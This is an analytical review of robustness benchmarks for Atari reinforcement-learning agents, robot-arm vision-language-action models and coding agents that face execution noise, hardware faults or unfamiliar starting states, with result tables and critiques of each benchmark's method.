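Machado and colleagues built sticky actions into a new version of the ALE and recommended them for training as well as testing. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for reinforcement learning research, turned them on by default. Sticky actions usually lowered the scores of DQN and its successor Rainbow, but Rainbow still outperformed DQN. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) also used a stickiness of 0.25 in all its experiments.

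Other researchers kept using no-op starts, which were still common in 2020, according to *First return, then explore*. That paper tested its agent, Go-Explore, with both no-op starts and sticky actions. The ALE's newer "v5" environments set stickiness to 0.25 by default, while the older "v4" ones set it to zero, so an Atari score is hard to interpret without knowing the setting.

Go-Explore uses memorised sequences as training examples for a closed-loop agent. In the first stage, as Uber describes it, the algorithm keeps an archive of game states and the best known sequence of actions leading to each. It returns to one of these states, explores from there and saves any improvement. A second stage, "robustification", uses the best sequences to train a policy that can handle noise.

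A lower score under sticky actions does not always mean that the policy is fragile. The agent in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) still beat the human baseline with sticky actions, but its average scores fell slightly. The paper attributes the fall to faulty training data. Part of the agent learns by predicting which action it took between two screens, and the recorded action is wrong whenever the emulator ignored the agent's choice. If this explanation is right, recording the executed action instead should recover most of the loss.

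### STORI and random replacement

Barsainyan, Lim and Liu (2025) argue in *STORI* that an agent that copes with sticky actions will not necessarily cope with other disturbances. They modified four Atari games to add several kinds of randomness, including execution noise, chance events and hidden parts of the screen. They then tested DreamerV3 and STORM, two agents that learn to predict how a game will unfold and use those predictions in training.

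STORI's execution noise has a 0.3 probability of replacing the agent's action with a random one. The paper gives sticky actions as an example of this type of noise, but its formula for them describes random replacement. The agents trained with this noise for 100,000 steps, and the scores below are averages over three training runs.

| Game | DreamerV3, normal | DreamerV3, random actions | STORM, normal | STORM, random actions |
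|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 60.7 | 8.7 | 24.2 | 9.2 |
| Boxing | 84.2 | 39.3 | 86.2 | 29.5 |
| Gopher | 3,235 | 1,137 | 3,812 | 1,304 |
| Bank Heist | 562 | 198 | 1,016 | 128 |

Every score fell by more than half. Sticky actions lowered DQN's scores far less, though DQN was tested on different games and trained for much longer. Even the best possible policy would lose some points, as on the slippery ice, and Barsainyan and colleagues do not estimate how many.

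DreamerV3's large lead over STORM in Breakout disappeared under noise. The lead was uncertain to begin with, since DreamerV3's normal score varied by about 42 points around its average of 61.

Barsainyan and colleagues attribute the differences between games to how easily a player can recover. In Breakout, one wrong paddle move can lose the ball. In Boxing, the player can retreat and try again, and several of the 18 actions have similar effects. Bank Heist needed a special rule limiting the random actions to a subset, because the player could otherwise drop a bomb at random and die instantly.

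A good score under disturbance can also come from avoiding the disturbance. In another version of Bank Heist, which hid the city's blocks in 75% of frames, DreamerV3 averaged 850 points, compared with 562 in the normal game, though both figures varied widely between runs. It stayed near the city gates and moved from city to city robbing the nearest banks, so it rarely needed to see the hidden blocks. Barsainyan and colleagues regard this as a shortcut rather than genuine robustness. The strategy is sensible in that version of the game but would probably help little if the disturbance also affected the gates.

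## Robot arms whose commands are executed wrongly

An Atari button press either takes effect or doesn't, but a robot arm can carry out a command slightly wrongly, for example by moving too far, in the wrong direction or too late. Researchers have studied these errors mainly in *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), which steer a robot using camera images and a written instruction.

Most of these tests use LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks for a single arm. *NS-VLA* (2026) describes LIBERO's four suites of ten tasks each. Spatial varies the layout but keeps the same objects, Object varies the object to pick up, and Goal varies the goal in a fixed scene. Long, also known as LIBERO-10, combines two to four basic movements in each instruction. The arm normally receives 20 commands per second, and each command takes one *step*. A VLA usually issues commands in batches called *chunks*,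 and it may carry out only part of a chunk before it takes a new observation.

### Eleven hardware faults

LIBERO-RIG, the benchmark by Cui and colleagues, changes the robot and its setup but keeps every task the same. Seven of its 11 faults, such as a bumped camera or a shifted robot base, change what the cameras show. The other four leave the images unchanged but rotate the direction of commands, alter their strength, run them at the wrong rate, or give the model false readings of the hand's position.

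Each fault has five severity levels. Cui and colleagues ran 500 episodes for every combination of suite, fault and level, a total of 881,500 across nine models. They also checked that the disturbed tasks were still solvable. Average success for the eight models that can attempt all four suites fell from 93.2% without faults to 91.4%, 84.5%, 76.7%, 59.1% and 50.9% at levels 1 to 5.

The levels of different faults do not match in size, so the most harmful fault varies by level. At level 3, success was lowest when the main camera was moved (44.8%). At level 4, it was lowest when the arm ran at a quarter of its normal rate (15.3%), and at level 5, when the commands were rotated by 25 degrees (27.9%).

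### Rotated, rescaled and mistimed commands

If an engineer mismeasures the camera's position relative to the arm, every movement can go off at an angle. LIBERO-RIG simulates this by rotating each movement about the vertical axis. OpenVLA-OFT solved 96.6% of episodes with no disturbance, 93.8% with a rotation of 5 degrees, 78.5% with 10, 54% with 15 and 14.5% with 25. At 10 degrees, a 10 cm movement ends 1.7 cm from the intended point, which is enough to miss the rim of a bowl.

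Making commands up to 50% too strong or too weak did much less harm. Averaged over the five levels, most models lost 4 to 7 percentage points. Cosmos Policy was the worst affected, losing 9.7 points on average and solving only 61.8% of episodes at the highest level. An arm that moves 20% too little still moves in the right direction, and its next movement starts from the position it actually reached. Cui and colleagues suggest that this keeps the errors from building up.

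The effect of a wrong control rate is less obvious. At 5 commands per second instead of 20, each command has four times as long to act. In normal operation the arm completes only about 17% of a requested movement before the next command arrives, so the models learn to request large movements. At the slower rate it completes about 64%, and the hand overshoots. When Cui and colleagues replayed one chunk of eight commands at both rates, the hand travelled 4.8 cm at the normal rate and 17.4 cm at the slow one. (This is a single chunk from a single episode, so it illustrates the mechanism but does not give a typical size.)

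A chunk of eight commands also lasts 1.6 seconds instead of 0.4, and the model gets no new images during that time. To find out what mattered most, Cui and colleagues tried two remedies at 5 commands per second: giving the models four times as long to finish the task, or keeping the time limit the same but having them take new images about as many times per second as usual.

| Share of clean success kept at 5 commands per second | No remedy | Four times as long | New images at the usual interval |
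|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 9.9% | 20.6% | 80.3% |
| π0.5 | 50.0% | 80.4% | 89.0% |

More frequent images helped both models more than extra time did. π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, lost less success even without these changes because it normally gets a new image after five commands, while OpenVLA-OFT carries out all eight in a chunk first. At 100 commands per second, π0.5 kept 92.9% of its clean success when it got a new image after every five commands, but only 49.0% when it had to complete chunks of ten. The software around a model sets how often it gets a new image, so an evaluator can change the model's robustness without changing the model itself.

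Training on disturbed images did not help with any of these faults. OFT-Plus is a version of OpenVLA-OFT with extra training on visual and other changes to the scene. It solved 78.7% of episodes when the main camera moved, compared with 59.0% for OpenVLA-OFT. But the two scored about the same when commands were rotated (66.3% for OFT-Plus and 67.3% for OpenVLA-OFT) or had the wrong strength (91.1% and 91.0%).

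### Increments and absolute positions

The rotated commands barely affected one model, X-VLA, which averaged 96.8% over the five levels, compared with 97.6% without faults. The other eight models output *delta* actions, which *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?* (2026) defines as increments from the arm's position when the command is sent. X-VLA outputs *absolute* actions, which are target positions in the robot's own coordinates.

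Suppose a model has to move the hand 8 cm and issues a chunk of eight 1 cm increments. If the arm rotates the direction of each increment by 25 degrees, the hand ends 3.5 cm from the intended point. Each increment starts from the hand's actual position but does not specify where the hand should have been by then, so the chunk cannot correct the error.

Now suppose the model sends the target itself, and the arm moves by a sixth of the remaining distance in each step. Without the fault, each step leaves 83% of that distance. With the fault, it leaves 85%, because the arm moves at an angle to the target but aims at it again at each step. After 20 steps, about 4% of the original distance is left instead of 3%.

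X-VLA's success is probably due in part to how LIBERO-RIG models the fault. The simulator rotates the movement from the hand's current position to the target but leaves the target correct. A real calibration error could misplace the target itself, and an arm with absolute commands would then steadily approach the wrong point. Because X-VLA also differs from the other models in training data and chunk length, and is the only model of its kind in the test, Cui and colleagues describe the link as an association.

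Other work supports the idea that errors in incremental (delta) commands add up. *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies* (2026) compared delta and absolute commands on physical AgileX robots and in simulation. Delta commands worked best when the robot carried out short stretches of movement between observations, and absolute commands worked best over longer stretches, as one would expect if errors accumulate between observations. According to *SPACE* (2026), absolute targets prevent small shortfalls from adding up but don't completely remove the arm's tracking error.

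Absolute commands also have a drawback. X-VLA has to choose its targets relative to the arm's reported position. When the errors in that position were largest, its success fell by 19.9 points, while no other model lost more than 4.

### Late commands and dropped commands

LIBERO-MOR, by Chen and colleagues, covers more of the system but has fewer episodes per condition. It tests 22 disturbances at three levels each, for a total of 93,800 episodes, including the clean ones. Across the seven models, clean success ranged from 79% to 97%, and average success under disturbance ranged from 39.68% to 62.68%.

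Of the three execution faults, one adds small random errors to the commands, one delays every command by 1, 3 or 5 steps, and one drops 5%, 10% or 20% of the commands, replacing each with "do not move". These are the success rates, in percent, for delayed and dropped commands in five of the models:

| Model | Clean | Delay 1 | Delay 3 | Delay 5 | Drop 5% | Drop 10% | Drop 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
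| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5 | 59.0 | 44.0 | 14.5 | 64.5 | 70.0 | 64.0 |
| π0.5 | 97.0 | 72.5 | 63.5 | 35.0 | 73.5 | 76.5 | 72.5 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 95.0 | 60.0 | 45.0 | 21.0 | 68.5 | 65.5 | 63.0 |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5 | 65.0 | 55.0 | 42.5 | 70.0 | 69.0 | 66.0 |
| UniVLA | 79.0 | 51.0 | 34.0 | 15.5 | 54.0 | 56.0 | 49.5 |

Averaged over the three levels, delay reduced success more than dropped commands did in all seven models. On average, the models kept 47.72% of their clean success with delays and 70.16% with drops.

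A dropped command is like a slip in the corridor of the grid example. The arm loses one step, the objects stay where they are, and the next image shows how far the hand still has to go. A delay makes the feedback misleading, because the image doesn't reflect commands that have been sent but not yet executed. Suppose the hand must move 10 cm at 1 cm per step, the model receives an image every ten steps, and commands arrive five steps late. At the second image, the hand has moved only 5 cm, so the model sends commands for another 5 cm. But five of the old commands are still on their way and will complete the movement. The new ones then carry the hand 5 cm too far, perhaps into the cup it was meant to grasp.

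Cui and colleagues also tested delays in a pilot study, where a delay of 8 steps (400 milliseconds) cut OpenVLA-OFT's success from 97% to 1%. They left this fault, the most destructive they measured, out of LIBERO-RIG because the surrounding software could remove it by waiting for the arm to settle before requesting new commands from the model. In the example above, waiting five steps before the second look would prevent the overshoot. Waiting works in LIBERO because objects there stay still unless something touches them, but it would be much less useful for picking parts off a moving conveyor belt.

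### Where CogACT overtakes AVA-VLA

CogACT and AVA-VLA are better described as tied on the clean test, where AVA-VLA led by only two episodes out of 200. CogACT led by almost nine points under disturbance, but because the clean scores were so close, this doesn't clearly show a change in ranking.

Execution faults contribute little to CogACT's lead over AVA-VLA. CogACT solved 57.06% of episodes with these faults, and AVA-VLA solved 52.39%. The gap was much wider for errors in the arm's reported position (56.83% against 39.78%). Roughly a third of the overall lead comes from one disturbance, which adds irrelevant clauses to the instruction. AVA-VLA solved at most 1.5% of those episodes at any level. For a buyer concerned only with execution faults, the case for CogACT is much weaker than the overall scores suggest.

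### Unrelated disturbances with similar losses

OpenVLA-OFT lost 28 points when 5% of its commands were dropped but, puzzlingly, hardly any more when 20% were. Other very mild disturbances in LIBERO-MOR lowered success by about as much. π0.5 solved 97.0% of clean episodes, but only 74.5% with light image compression (JPEG quality 90), 74.0% with slightly changed lighting, 73.0% with random command errors of about 1%, and 76.0% with tiny errors in its joint readings. The five models in the table above kept between 64% and 78% of their clean success under each of these disturbances at its mildest. In LIBERO-RIG, by contrast, the models kept 98% at the lowest level.

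It seems unlikely that such different disturbances would all do the same damage, so part of the loss may come from the test setup, such as the step limit. Chen and colleagues report a limit of 220 steps for every episode. *PREM* (2026) allows 220 steps for Spatial, 280 for Object, 300 for Goal and 520 for Long, and *WorldFailBench* (2026) also gives π0.5 520 steps on the Long tasks. Long tasks make up a quarter of the total, so if models can rarely finish them in 220 steps, overall success can't rise much above 75%. π0.5 stays close to that level under mild disturbances.

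However, π0.5 solved 194 of the 200 clean episodes, so it must have solved at least 44 of the 50 Long ones. Perhaps the clean episodes had a longer limit, or perhaps the models finish the Long tasks so close to the limit that any small delay makes them fail.

Neither explanation fits the finding that π0.5 solved 75.5% of episodes with one irrelevant object added to the scene but 93.0% with five. It must have solved most of the Long tasks to reach 93.0%, so the step limit explains at most part of the loss, and the claim that the setup causes some of it remains an inference. The results for each suite, which Chen and colleagues provide in separate data files, would show whether the mild disturbances mostly affect the Long tasks.

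A more direct check would be to run the disturbance code with its strength set to zero. LIBERO-RIG happens to include a similar check, because one of its models, NORA, does not use the camera on the robot's wrist and so cannot be affected by moving it. Across 2,000 episodes with that camera moved, NORA's number of successes changed by only four.

Until someone makes that check for LIBERO-MOR, its comparisons between disturbances are more reliable than its comparisons with clean runs. Delays clearly reduced success more than dropped commands did, since both were tested under the same conditions. But the reported losses of 34 to 45 points relative to clean runs may overstate how fragile the models are.

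### Opposite results for errors in the reported position

False readings of the hand's position were harmless on average in LIBERO-RIG but among the worst disturbances in LIBERO-MOR. Two models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, were tested on both benchmarks, which allows a direct comparison. The noise sizes below are standard deviations, which give the typical size of the random errors.

| Benchmark | Position and rotation noise | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
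|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-RIG | none | 96.6% | 96.9% |
| LIBERO-RIG | 50 mm, 8° | 94.7% | 96.8% |
| LIBERO-MOR | none | 92.5% | 97.0% |
| LIBERO-MOR | 10 mm, 5° | 52.0% | 68.5% |
| LIBERO-MOR | 30 mm, 10° | 24.0% | 48.0% |
| LIBERO-MOR | 50 mm, 15° | 11.5% | 31.0% |

LIBERO-MOR's mildest noise lowered scores far more than LIBERO-RIG's strongest, even though it was smaller in both position and rotation, so LIBERO-MOR's larger rotations don't explain the conflict. The choice of models can't explain it either. The step limit may lower all the LIBERO-MOR scores, but it applies equally to the mild disturbances that left π0.5 at about 74%, so it doesn't explain a fall to 31%.

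The most likely cause is where the noise enters. In LIBERO-RIG, only the model receives the false position. The controller that moves the arm still reads the true one, which Cui and colleagues checked before running the test. In their separate test of controller noise, OpenVLA-OFT solved 99.0% of Spatial episodes with errors of 2 mm, 98.0% with 5 mm, 89.0% with 10 mm and 47.0% with 20 mm (100 episodes each). This steep fall looks much more like the LIBERO-MOR results.

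LIBERO-MOR also shows signs that its noise affected the arm's movement directly. Chen and colleagues describe the noise as a change to the model's input, but their settings list its injection point as "State" and that of missing position readings as "Sensor". In the strongest missing-reading test, zeros replace every reading. π0.5 still solved 70.5% of those episodes and GR00T-N1.7 64.5%, about the same as under the mild disturbances. With the strongest position noise, they solved 31.0% and 16.5%. Models that perform this well without any readings should not perform so much worse with wrong ones, unless the error also moves the arm.

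This argument isn't conclusive, because a reading that jumps about might confuse a model more than a constant zero. OpenVLA-OFT, AVA-VLA and TBD-VLA almost always failed when they received only zeros, so they clearly relied on the readings in LIBERO-MOR. But in LIBERO-RIG, OpenVLA-OFT solved 97.0% of the Spatial episodes even when its position reading was random or frozen. The results may differ because zeros are further from anything in the model's training data, or because the two teams connected the model to the simulator differently.

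LIBERO-RIG is the better evidence on errors that affect only the position reported to the model, because of its checks and its separate controller test. Its finding that these errors are harmless holds only on average across models. X-VLA performed much worse with them, while NORA and MolmoAct were unaffected because they never receive the reading. A faulty position sensor on a real arm would usually give wrong readings to both the model and the controller, so the controller test is the better guide to the effects of such a fault.

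### A short burst of random movement

The faults in LIBERO-RIG last for the whole episode. In *Learning Robust Execution in Robotic Manipulation with Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested a disturbance that occurs only once. At a random moment, it replaces the robot's commands with random ones for five steps, about a quarter of a second at LIBERO's usual rate.

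Zhang and colleagues also trained a supervising policy that decides every five steps whether the robot model should carry on. It bases this decision on the arm's recent positions and commands, along with two scores. One score measures whether the arm is moving smoothly and as far as its commands imply, and the other compares the episode with 50 successful ones. When something looks wrong, the supervisor can return the arm to a good position from the last 15 steps, or to one from the last 30 steps where it was not touching anything. It can also restart the episode, which they count as a failure. The robot model does not change.

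Averaged over the four suites, the success rates are:

| Model | Clean, alone | Disturbed, alone | Clean, supervised | Disturbed, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 69.2% | 42.8% | 86.5% | 77.1% |
| π0 | 92.8% | 52.5% | 95.4% | 84.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.3% | 62.9% | 96.9% | 89.8% |
| Diffusion Policy | 71.8% | 42.2% | 82.2% | 70.0% |

A quarter of a second of random movement lowered the scores of π0 and π0.5, the two strongest models, by more than 33 points. Scores fell most on the Long tasks, where π0.5 dropped from 92.4% to 40.2%. However, the random movements were large, with values from −3 to 3, while LIBERO-RIG limits movement commands to between −1 and 1. If the simulator here applied the same limit, about two thirds of the random values would become full-strength commands.

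The supervisor recovered most of the loss. For π0.5, it reduced the robustness drop from 33.5 points to 7.1. OpenVLA also gained 17 points on clean episodes, so part of the improvement for the weaker models comes from correcting their ordinary mistakes. Successful episodes became 5% to 15% longer, which matters little unless the step limit is tight.

The method addresses unfamiliar states, the same problem that traps agents in the side pockets of the grid. The supervisor returns the arm to a position where the model already performs well, rather than teaching the model what to do in an unfamiliar one. It can't put objects back, so the task still fails if a cup has rolled out of reach. The supervisor also needs separate training for each task, with up to a million decisions and 50 successful runs for comparison.

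### Tests on physical arms

All these disturbance results come from simulation. LIBERO-RIG and LIBERO-MOR use LIBERO's single simulated arm, and Zhang and colleagues leave real-world tests to future work. Their supervisor gets its contact signal from the simulator, so a physical robot would need force sensors or some other way to detect touch.

Few tests appear to deliberately introduce the same faults on physical arms. *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors* (2026) calls the robustness of VLAs to execution errors "largely underexplored", even though physical arms often deviate from their commands without any artificial fault. It also notes that real errors depend on the arm's current state and recent movements. For example, a loose joint may be accurate while it keeps turning one way but slip each time it reverses. Random noise that doesn't depend on the arm's history can't reproduce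 this pattern, so a model could cope well with one kind of error and badly with the other.

Some mechanical faults also limit what the robot can do. *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults* (2026) studies locked joints, joints with a reduced range and joints with extra friction. A model can often compensate for commands that are 20% too weak by issuing more of them. But repeating a command won't move a locked joint, so the arm has to reach the object by a different movement, if one exists.

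## Robots and coding agents that begin from an unfamiliar state

Execution noise can strike at any step of an episode. With a *perturbed start*, the disturbance comes once, before the agent's first action. The episode begins from a state other than the benchmark's standard one, the goal stays the same, and every action then takes effect exactly as chosen. (Atari's no-op and human starts belong to this type.)

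A slip partway through an episode, like an unfamiliar start, leaves the agent in a state it did not plan for, so both tests measure whether the agent can finish from there. Let V(s) be the probability that the agent completes the task from state s if nothing further goes wrong, where s includes the number of steps left and anything the agent remembers. Clean success is the average of V over the standard starts, and success with perturbed starts is the average over the new ones. After a single slip to state s′, the chance of success is V(s′).

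In the slippery corridor, both closed-loop agents scored 100% on the clean test, but a perturbed start reveals a difference between them. If they begin in a side pocket next to the first square, with 20 turns and no slips, the agent that can get out of pockets reaches the goal in 17 moves and scores 100%, while the other gets stuck and scores zero.

The lane agent, however, would score 100% from every square of the lane, even though a single slip over the drop ends its episode. Perturbed starts test only how an agent copes after a disturbance, so they don't measure the risk of a fall, which leaves the agent no chance to act.

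### An arm that starts in a different pose

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varies seven aspects of the LIBERO household tasks: the arm's starting pose, the camera, the object layout, the instruction, the lighting, the background and the image quality. To vary the starting pose, it adds random offsets of 0.1 to 0.5 to the arm's initial joint angles. The paper gives no unit, but simulators usually measure joint angles in radians, which would make the range about 6 to 29 degrees. If the hand is half a metre from the shoulder joint, turning that joint by 0.5 radians moves the hand about 25 cm. The objects stay where they were, so the model mainly has to bring the hand back to a familiar approach.

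Fei and colleagues summarise their results as a fall from 95% to below 30% under "modest perturbations", and name the camera and the arm's starting pose as the worst factors. But π0 was the only model with a clean score above 90% that fell below 30% when the starting pose changed, dropping from 94.2% to 6.6%. It scored 15.8% with a changed camera. OpenVLA-OFT came close with a changed starting pose, falling from 97.1% to 37.2%. Across all ten models, average success fell from 90.6% to 30.5%.

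The models' ranking also changed. NORA scored 6 points below π0 on the clean test but more than 34 points above it with changed starting poses.

Fei and colleagues attribute the losses to models that have not learned well how the arm's joints and movements relate. Gaps in the training data could also cause such losses, and one of their experiments provides some evidence for this. They retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 recordings that varied the scene, camera, lighting, instructions and image quality, but not the starting pose. Success with changed cameras rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, while success with changed starting poses rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

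These recordings came from replaying the original movements in altered scenes and keeping the successful runs. Replay works when only the lighting or the camera changes. The same movements would usually miss the object if the arm started in a different pose, so replay can't easily supply the missing examples of other starting poses.

### Results from 2026

Later researchers used a filtered version of the test. Fei and colleagues had generated 2,000 changed starts, but they removed variants that all or most of their models solved and balanced the rest, which left 1,550. All the disturbed scores in this table come from the filtered set:

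| Model | Clean | Changed arm pose | Drop (points) | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94.2% | 6.0% | 88.2 | 6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 31.9% | 65.2 | 33% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 46.2% | 49.0 | 49% |
| ABot-M0 | 96.75% | 60.77% | 36.0 | 63% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, trained on LIBERO | 74.4% | 37.9% | 36.5 | 51% |

In *RoboSeed*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that their version of the robot model ABot-M0 solved 1,935 of 2,000 clean episodes (96.75%) and 942 of the 1,550 with a changed arm pose (60.77%). The arm-pose score was its worst among the seven factors, well below its 94.92% with changed lighting. The model had no extra training for the disturbances. Its lead over UniVLA is probably real but slightly overstated, because the filter removed starts that were easy for the 2025 models.

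The last model in the table works quite differently. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (November 2026), Tang, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B, a general-purpose language model, by trial and error in simulation, without demonstrations to copy. Before each move, the model looks at the camera images, reasons at length and states where the hand should go next. The version trained only on LIBERO lost 36.5 points when the arm's starting pose changed, more than under any other LIBERO-Plus factor.

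The Qwen model's score dropped by almost the same amount as ABot-M0's, but it started lower, so the model kept a smaller share of its clean score.

The model depends heavily on the starting pose, which is surprising because it has no demonstrations to imitate. One possible reason is that it has limited room for its images and reasoning, and it ran out in 19% of Goal tasks and 33% of Long tasks even in clean episodes. A hand that starts further from the object needs extra moves, each with its own images and reasoning. Tang and colleagues do not test this explanation, but a run with more room would.

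### Objects that have swapped places

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) changed the other half of the starting state, the positions of the objects. They point out that LIBERO tests models on the same tasks they trained on, with shifts in object position too small to notice. Their position test makes objects swap places. If the soup and the butter are swapped, for example, the instruction is still "pick up the soup", but the arm has to go where the butter used to be.

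OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded on the Goal suite with swapped positions, and π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time. *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) reports that MolmoAct and NORA also score zero on almost every position test on the LIBERO-PRO leaderboard.

Much milder layout changes reduced success far less. π0 solved 70.4% of the LIBERO-Plus episodes with a changed layout. According to *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026), LIBERO-Plus shifts the target and adds distracting objects, while LIBERO-PRO swaps the locations. The LIBERO-Plus figure also includes episodes in which the target did not move.

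Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models memorise movements. When an object moved, the hand went towards its old location. When the team removed the object, the arm still reached for the usual place and closed its gripper on air. Replacing the instruction with random letters barely changed the movement. Zero successes after a swap would not be enough to show memorisation, since a model might confuse two similar packages.

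These observations are strong evidence that the models memorised a destination, the place where the object stood in training. The models seem to correct their course towards it rather than replay fixed commands like the Brute, since most of them coped well in LIBERO-RIG with commands that were too strong or too weak. The Brute would fail as soon as its movements came out too short.

The swapped tasks are mostly solvable, so the zeros reflect a weakness of the models. Singh and Kanjilal trained a much smaller model, RageVLA, on about 133,000 simulated recordings, most of them with every object at a random position. A separate part of RageVLA finds the objects in the camera image and passes their positions to the part that chooses movements. With swapped positions, RageVLA solved 53% of Spatial, 51% of Long and 94% of Object tasks, but it did not beat π0.5 on Goal. A perfect score may be impossible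 because some swapped layouts begin with objects colliding.

Singh and Kanjilal also tested whether RageVLA uses the positions it perceives. When they shuffled the list of object positions but left the camera images correct, the model's success on Object tasks fell from 96.5% to 21.5%. The shuffling would barely have affected a model that replayed memorised paths.

On the clean test, π0.5 solved 96.9% of tasks and Tang and colleagues' Qwen model solved 74.4%. When objects swapped places, π0.5 solved 20.8% and the Qwen model, which had never trained on rearranged scenes, solved 57.5%. The Qwen model lost 16.9 points in the swap but 36.5 when the arm's pose changed, so coping with one kind of unfamiliar start evidently doesn't guarantee coping with another.

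### Coding agents that inherit unfinished work

A coding agent may also start from an unfamiliar state, for example when an earlier agent has reported a job as complete but left a mistake in it. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a test from such situations, using tasks from two benchmarks. DeepSWE tasks involve changing an existing codebase, and Terminal-Bench tasks involve operating a whole computer through typed commands. In both, the results are checked by hidden tests.

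They created the starting states in four stages:

1. Three language models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen-3.8-27B and GLM-5.3) attempted each task from its clean start, with up to eight hours per attempt.
2. The team kept an attempt only if the model had declared the task complete, had made lasting changes and had failed the hidden tests for reasons other than a technical fault.
3. Two people independently checked that the attempt was a coherent effort at the task, and that the request and the hidden tests agreed about what it required.
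4. The team rebuilt the state that each attempt had left behind, including any installed software and running programs on Terminal-Bench.

This produced 198 starting states from 111 tasks. The work in them looks nearly finished, and half of the DeepSWE states already pass at least 98.4% of the hidden tests.

A second agent then receives the original request and the inherited state. The hidden tests, software around the model, time limit and other budgets are the same as in the clean run. Nobody tells the agent about the earlier failed attempt, though it can see the changed files.

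Li and colleagues checked that each rebuilt state works and still fails the hidden tests, but they did not directly check that the task can still be solved from there. This is hardly a problem on DeepSWE, because the agent can discard the inherited changes with a standard version-control command and start again from the original code. A policy that always did so should score about as well as it would from a clean start. Terminal-Bench has no such simple way to reset, so some of its tasks could be harder from the rebuilt state than from the original one, or even impossible within the limits.

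These are the success rates, in percent, on the same tasks from both kinds of start:

| Agent | DeepSWE, clean | DeepSWE, inherited | Terminal-Bench, clean | Terminal-Bench, inherited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 72.2 | 20.0 | 47.6 | 14.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 68.9 | 15.4 | 38.1 | 14.3 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 65.6 | 33.5 | 71.4 | 36.5 |
| Kimi-K2.8-Preview | 57.8 | 13.0 | 42.9 | 20.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-Flash | 51.1 | 30.6 | 33.3 | 12.7 |

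Every agent's score fell by at least 20 points. GLM-5.3-Flash beat Qwen-3.8-Flash by 17.8 points on clean DeepSWE tasks but trailed it by 15.2 points on inherited ones.

### Failures on tasks the agent had already solved

Li and colleagues also separately analyzed the tasks that each of three agents (Gemini-3.8-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash) had solved from a clean start. When the agents began those tasks from inherited states, they failed 63.4% to 79.0% of the time on DeepSWE and 61.9% to 81.3% on Terminal-Bench. Conditional retention was therefore 21% to 37% on DeepSWE and 19% to 38% on Terminal-Bench.

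The Terminal-Bench rates are rough estimates because they come from only seven to ten solved tasks per agent, compared with 46 to 65 for DeepSWE. The 81.3% rate for GLM-5.3-Flash, for instance, comes from eight tasks. Some of the failures might also have occurred in a second clean run.

Qwen-3.8-Flash's performance on DeepSWE looks very different depending on the measure. Its retention ratio is 60%, by far the best of the three models, but its conditional retention is only about 37%. When it inherited earlier work, it solved roughly a quarter of the tasks it had failed from a clean start, compared with 8% for Gemini-3.8-Flash and 3% for GLM-5.3-Flash. Either the earlier attempts had already done a part that Qwen-3.8-Flash found difficult, or its results vary more from run to run. Either way, its small overall drop overstates how well it finishes inherited work.

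### Why the inherited mistakes survive

Bad luck on a second attempt can't explain most of the loss on DeepSWE. In 58.9% to 88.2% of failed runs, depending on the agent, exactly the same hidden tests failed at the end as at the beginning. From a clean start, the same agents passed 72.8% to 88.4% of those tests.

In one case, Gemini-3.8-Flash inherited code that failed 11 hidden tests, all of which the model had passed in its own clean run. It looked through the changes, ran the visible tests, which all passed, and submitted the work without editing any files.

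Li and colleagues call this *acceptance bias*. The agents use the inherited work to decide what remains to be done and don't check it against the request. In every DeepSWE run, the agent inspected the earlier changes but never discarded them entirely. The earlier attempt had often left out a file that the reference solution changes. The agents changed such files in 40.5% to 47.9% of runs from a clean start, but in only 6.7% to 15.0% of runs from an inherited start.

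The coding agents fail in almost the opposite way from the robots. They rely too much on the changed starting state, while a robot arm that reaches for an empty spot behaves as if it had started from the standard one.

GPT-6-Sol identified the fault and tried to repair it in 11 of 30 failed runs that Li and colleagues examined, while three of the other agents each did so in at most two of 30. It still lost 32 points on DeepSWE, so spotting the fault is not enough on its own.

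For the three agents in the conditional analysis, runs that kept more of the inherited code succeeded 14.0 to 22.7 percentage points less often than runs that kept less. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a well-hidden mistake could make an agent both keep the code and fail. Telling a random half of the agents to start again from the original code would be a better test.

### What population of starts each score covers

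LIBERO-Plus draws its arm poses at random, but nobody has shown that real arms start in these poses equally often. An arm that a technician has just bumped may be off by two degrees far more often than by 25. Fei and colleagues also removed 450 of the original 2,000 starts, which made the set harder than the random draw. ABot-M0's 60.77% therefore does not estimate its success from a random offset. But even if ABot-M0 had succeeded from all 450 removed starts, it would have scored only 69.6% on the original 2,000, 27 points below its clean score.

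LIBERO-PRO swaps fixed pairs of objects that its designers chose, so its layouts are neither a random sample nor a record of real ones. Each suite's 500 episodes come from ten tasks with 50 starting states each, so they vary far less than 500 independent layouts would. A model that scores zero cannot handle these swaps, but the score is weak evidence of how often the model would fail in a kitchen where people put things back slightly out of place.

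SWE-Residual is the only one of the three that takes its starting states from real earlier attempts. It includes only work that a model declared complete but that was wrong. An agent that takes over a colleague's job will sometimes find correct work, or unfinished work with an obvious gap. The failure rates of 60% to 80% therefore apply to handovers with a hidden mistake, and the rate over all handovers also depends on how common such mistakes are. The attempts come from three language models and none from human programmers.

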